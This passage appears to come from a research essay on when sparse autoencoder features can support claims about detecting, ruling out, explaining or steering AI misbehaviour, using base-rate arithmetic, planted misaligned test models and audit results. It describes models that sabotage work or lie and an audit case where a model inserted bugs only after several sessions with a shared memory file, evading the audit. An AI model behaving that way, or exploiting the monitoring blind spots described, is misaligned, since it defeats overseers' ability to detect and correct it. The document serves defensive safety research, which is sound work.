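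A rate near 1% is realistic for a first screen. One of Anthropic's text monitors flags 1.2% of the internal traffic it covers. A second stage then filters out common false alarms, and people review about 50 transcripts a week. In the example, a second stage that kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave 81 true alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If both fire on honest discussions of fraud, the second stage removes few of those false alarms.

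The team also has to compare the feature with a linear probe on the same cases and at the same false-positive rate. Barez and colleagues recommend considering probes when the concept is already known. If the probe is clearly better, the SAE feature may still detect the behaviour, but the team has no good reason to rely on it.

### Absence

A feature's silence is informative only if the dictionary would have contained a suitable feature. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model occasionally sabotages work, and a 70% chance that the dictionary would have a working feature for sabotage if it did. The team monitors so many sessions that a working feature would almost certainly have fired, but no candidate feature does. The chance that the model sabotages work falls to

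$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3.2\%$$

Monitoring more sessions can't reduce this figure, because the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the dictionary has no working feature. If the team could raise its confidence in the dictionary from 70% to 95%, the risk would fall to 0.6%.

Raising that confidence is difficult. Goldowsky-Dill points out that a dictionary generally learns only features that occur on some of its training inputs, while a feature of high concern should almost never fire in normal use. The team therefore has to get examples elsewhere, and could train the SAE on an earlier version of the model without safety training, on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write, or on a model prompted or perturbed to misbehave. All of these depend on the feature working the same way in the deployed model. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers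 could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. A reply on behalf of the sketch agrees that finding such features is an open problem and suggests that a combination of features might work better than one.

The most direct evidence would come from planting the behaviour in test models and checking whether the SAE finds it. Grosse's sketch includes a version of this step, in which one team tries to build a misaligned model that can misbehave in a specific situation without the tests detecting it. Several further conditions follow from the results on training data and audits, though no source sets them out as a standard:

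- The team should use the same SAE recipe as for the real model, and several test models that misbehave in different ways.
- The SAE's training text should not include documents that describe the planted behaviour, since an earlier SAE succeeded in an audit only when it had trained on such documents.
- The people who choose the features should not know what the behaviour is.
- The behaviour should be as rare in the SAE's training text as it would be in real use.

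A dictionary is much less likely to learn a rare behaviour than a common one. Suppose each session has 1,000 tokens, and one session in 10,000 contains ten tokens of sabotage. Sabotage then accounts for one token in a million. By the rule of thumb from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about a million live features to have an even chance of representing it. If the test model sabotages every session, sabotage takes up one token in 100, and even a small dictionary would probably learn it. Success in that test would therefore be weak evidence that a dictionary can represent sabotage in the real model.

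Anthropic's tests show that auditing a few deliberately misaligned models establishes little about what an audit would catch. The company has run four such exercises, using its practical audit methods rather than an SAE alone. In the most recent one, the model put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although separate monitoring of the model's work caught it. Anthropic concludes that its audits may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations they cover. Even if the audits had caught all four models, and the models had been independent samples of possible misbehaviour, the result would have supported a claim of only 47% recall.

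An absence claim also has to meet the recall requirement for detection, and the model has to keep showing the planted behaviour when reconstructions replace its activations. With today's evidence, a feature that does not activate could support at most a narrow statement, such as "the model did not show these five kinds of sabotage in these sessions".

### Explanation

To explain why a model lied in a particular case, a researcher has to remove the suspected feature in that case and check whether the model still lies. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a feature is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and preferring findings that hold across different SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues also want explicit reproducibility checks for claims about individual features.

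None of them specifies a number of training runs. A reasonable minimum is five new seeds at the original width, plus one dictionary half as wide and one twice as wide. Finding the feature in all five new runs shows only that it recurs in at least 55% of runs, but that would rule out an accident of one seed. A feature that appears in one run out of 20 would appear in all five by luck about three times in ten million. At the larger width, a small group of features may have replaced the original one. The explanation can still hold if removing the group has the same effect as removing the original feature.

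Researchers should match features by when they fire as well as by direction. Zhang and Wang describe a pair in one SAE whose decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, above the common matching cutoff of 0.7. One feature fired on "the" and the other mostly on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. If the two had come from different training runs, a comparison of decoder directions would have counted them as the same feature.

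If other training runs represent the same thing with different features, the explanation should refer to the subspace the runs share, not to one feature with a convenient label.

### Control

A feature can pass every test for monitoring and fail at steering, or the reverse. Bal found a case of the reverse in the toy model, which represented two concepts as opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for both, which fired every time the first concept was present and never in 500 samples with the second. Yet setting the feature to a negative value raised the second concept strongly and selectively. A monitor that used this feature to detect the second concept would have missed it in all 500 samples.

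Bal's matching method did not check whether directions pointed the same way or opposite ways, so this match would have failed a stricter comparison. The study's rates are also unstable. In a poorly trained SAE, 77% of matched features never fired on their concept in the first run, compared with 17% in a later one. The example still shows why Bal asks for monitoring and steering to be validated separately.

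For steering, the team needs the usual controls (random directions, a dose curve, a difference-of-means direction and tests of unrelated abilities). It also has to decide in advance how much damage it will accept, so that it can't pick the steering strength that looks best after seeing the results. For example, it might require harmful compliance to fall by half while scores on knowledge, mathematics and harmless requests each fall by no more than one percentage point. No source sets such a limit, and the right one depends on what the model is for.

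Bal also recommends repeating the validation whenever the SAE is retrained, and tying each SAE to the exact model version and data used in its tests. Both recommendations apply to all four claims. A developer that updates its model every month would have to repeat the tests each time.

### The requirements together

The last column separates what published work asks for from what is inferred here from the evidence and the arithmetic.

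| Claim | Required evidence | Disqualifying result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | For 95% recall, 59 independent cases of each kind without a miss, some from new settings; false alarms measured at the expected base rate; a linear probe and a frozen-encoder control on the same cases | The feature misses most cases of one kind, the probe is clearly better, or a random feature does as well | Recall: Lan and colleagues. Probe: Barez and colleagues. Frozen control: Korznikov and colleagues. Sample sizes and testing by kind: inference |
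| Absence | Everything required for detection; success on several planted models with realistically rare behaviour; reconstructions that preserve the behaviour | The features miss a planted model, or the behaviour stops when reconstructions replace the activations | Planted models: Grosse's sketch and Goldowsky-Dill. Rarity and reconstruction: inference |
| Explanation | Removal of the feature on the occasion in question; recurrence across five new seeds and two other widths | The behaviour continues after removal, or new runs contain no feature or small group with the same role | Necessity and consistency: Barez and colleagues. Reproducibility: Ghosh and colleagues. Number of runs: inference |
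| Control | A change in the behaviour itself, larger than random directions produce; side effects within a limit set in advance | Random directions work as well, a simple direction does the same with less damage, or side effects exceed the limit | Separate test for steering: Bal. Limit on side effects: inference |

### When a flawed tool is good enough

Someone who uses an SAE to look for problems may reasonably object that these requirements are far too strict. If they check every lead with another method, a wrong lead wastes only the time spent checking it.

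The base-rate example supports this objection. Reviewers who read 50 random sessions a week would find a bad one about once every 200 weeks. If they read 50 of the detector's alarms instead, they would find one about every two weeks, or about 90 times as often, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false.

Bal accepts this kind of use, where a feature sends cases for closer review but never triggers an automatic action or replaces checks on what the model writes. The check on each lead has to be independent of the dictionary. Reviewers can search the training data for a suspected fault, but they can't rely on asking a language model whether other features from the same SAE fit the story, because the same error could affect both the lead and the check. The check also has to be quick enough to run on most leads, and the leads have to be better than those from a simpler tool, since reviewers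 could spend the same hours following up a probe or comparing neurons.

The argument fails when every instance matters. If the detector covers a million sessions a week, it raises about 10,000 alarms, and reviewers who read 50 of them will probably see none or one of the 90 bad sessions it caught. This review may be enough to discover that the model has a problem, but it does almost nothing to stop the harm.

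Good leads also don't show how many problems remain, but a second method can give a rough estimate. Suppose an SAE-based audit confirms five faults in a model, and a neuron-based audit finds four, two of which are among the SAE's five. If the two methods find faults independently, the total is about 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The audits found seven distinct faults between them, so about three are still undiscovered. In practice, both methods probably find the same easy faults, which would make the true total higher.
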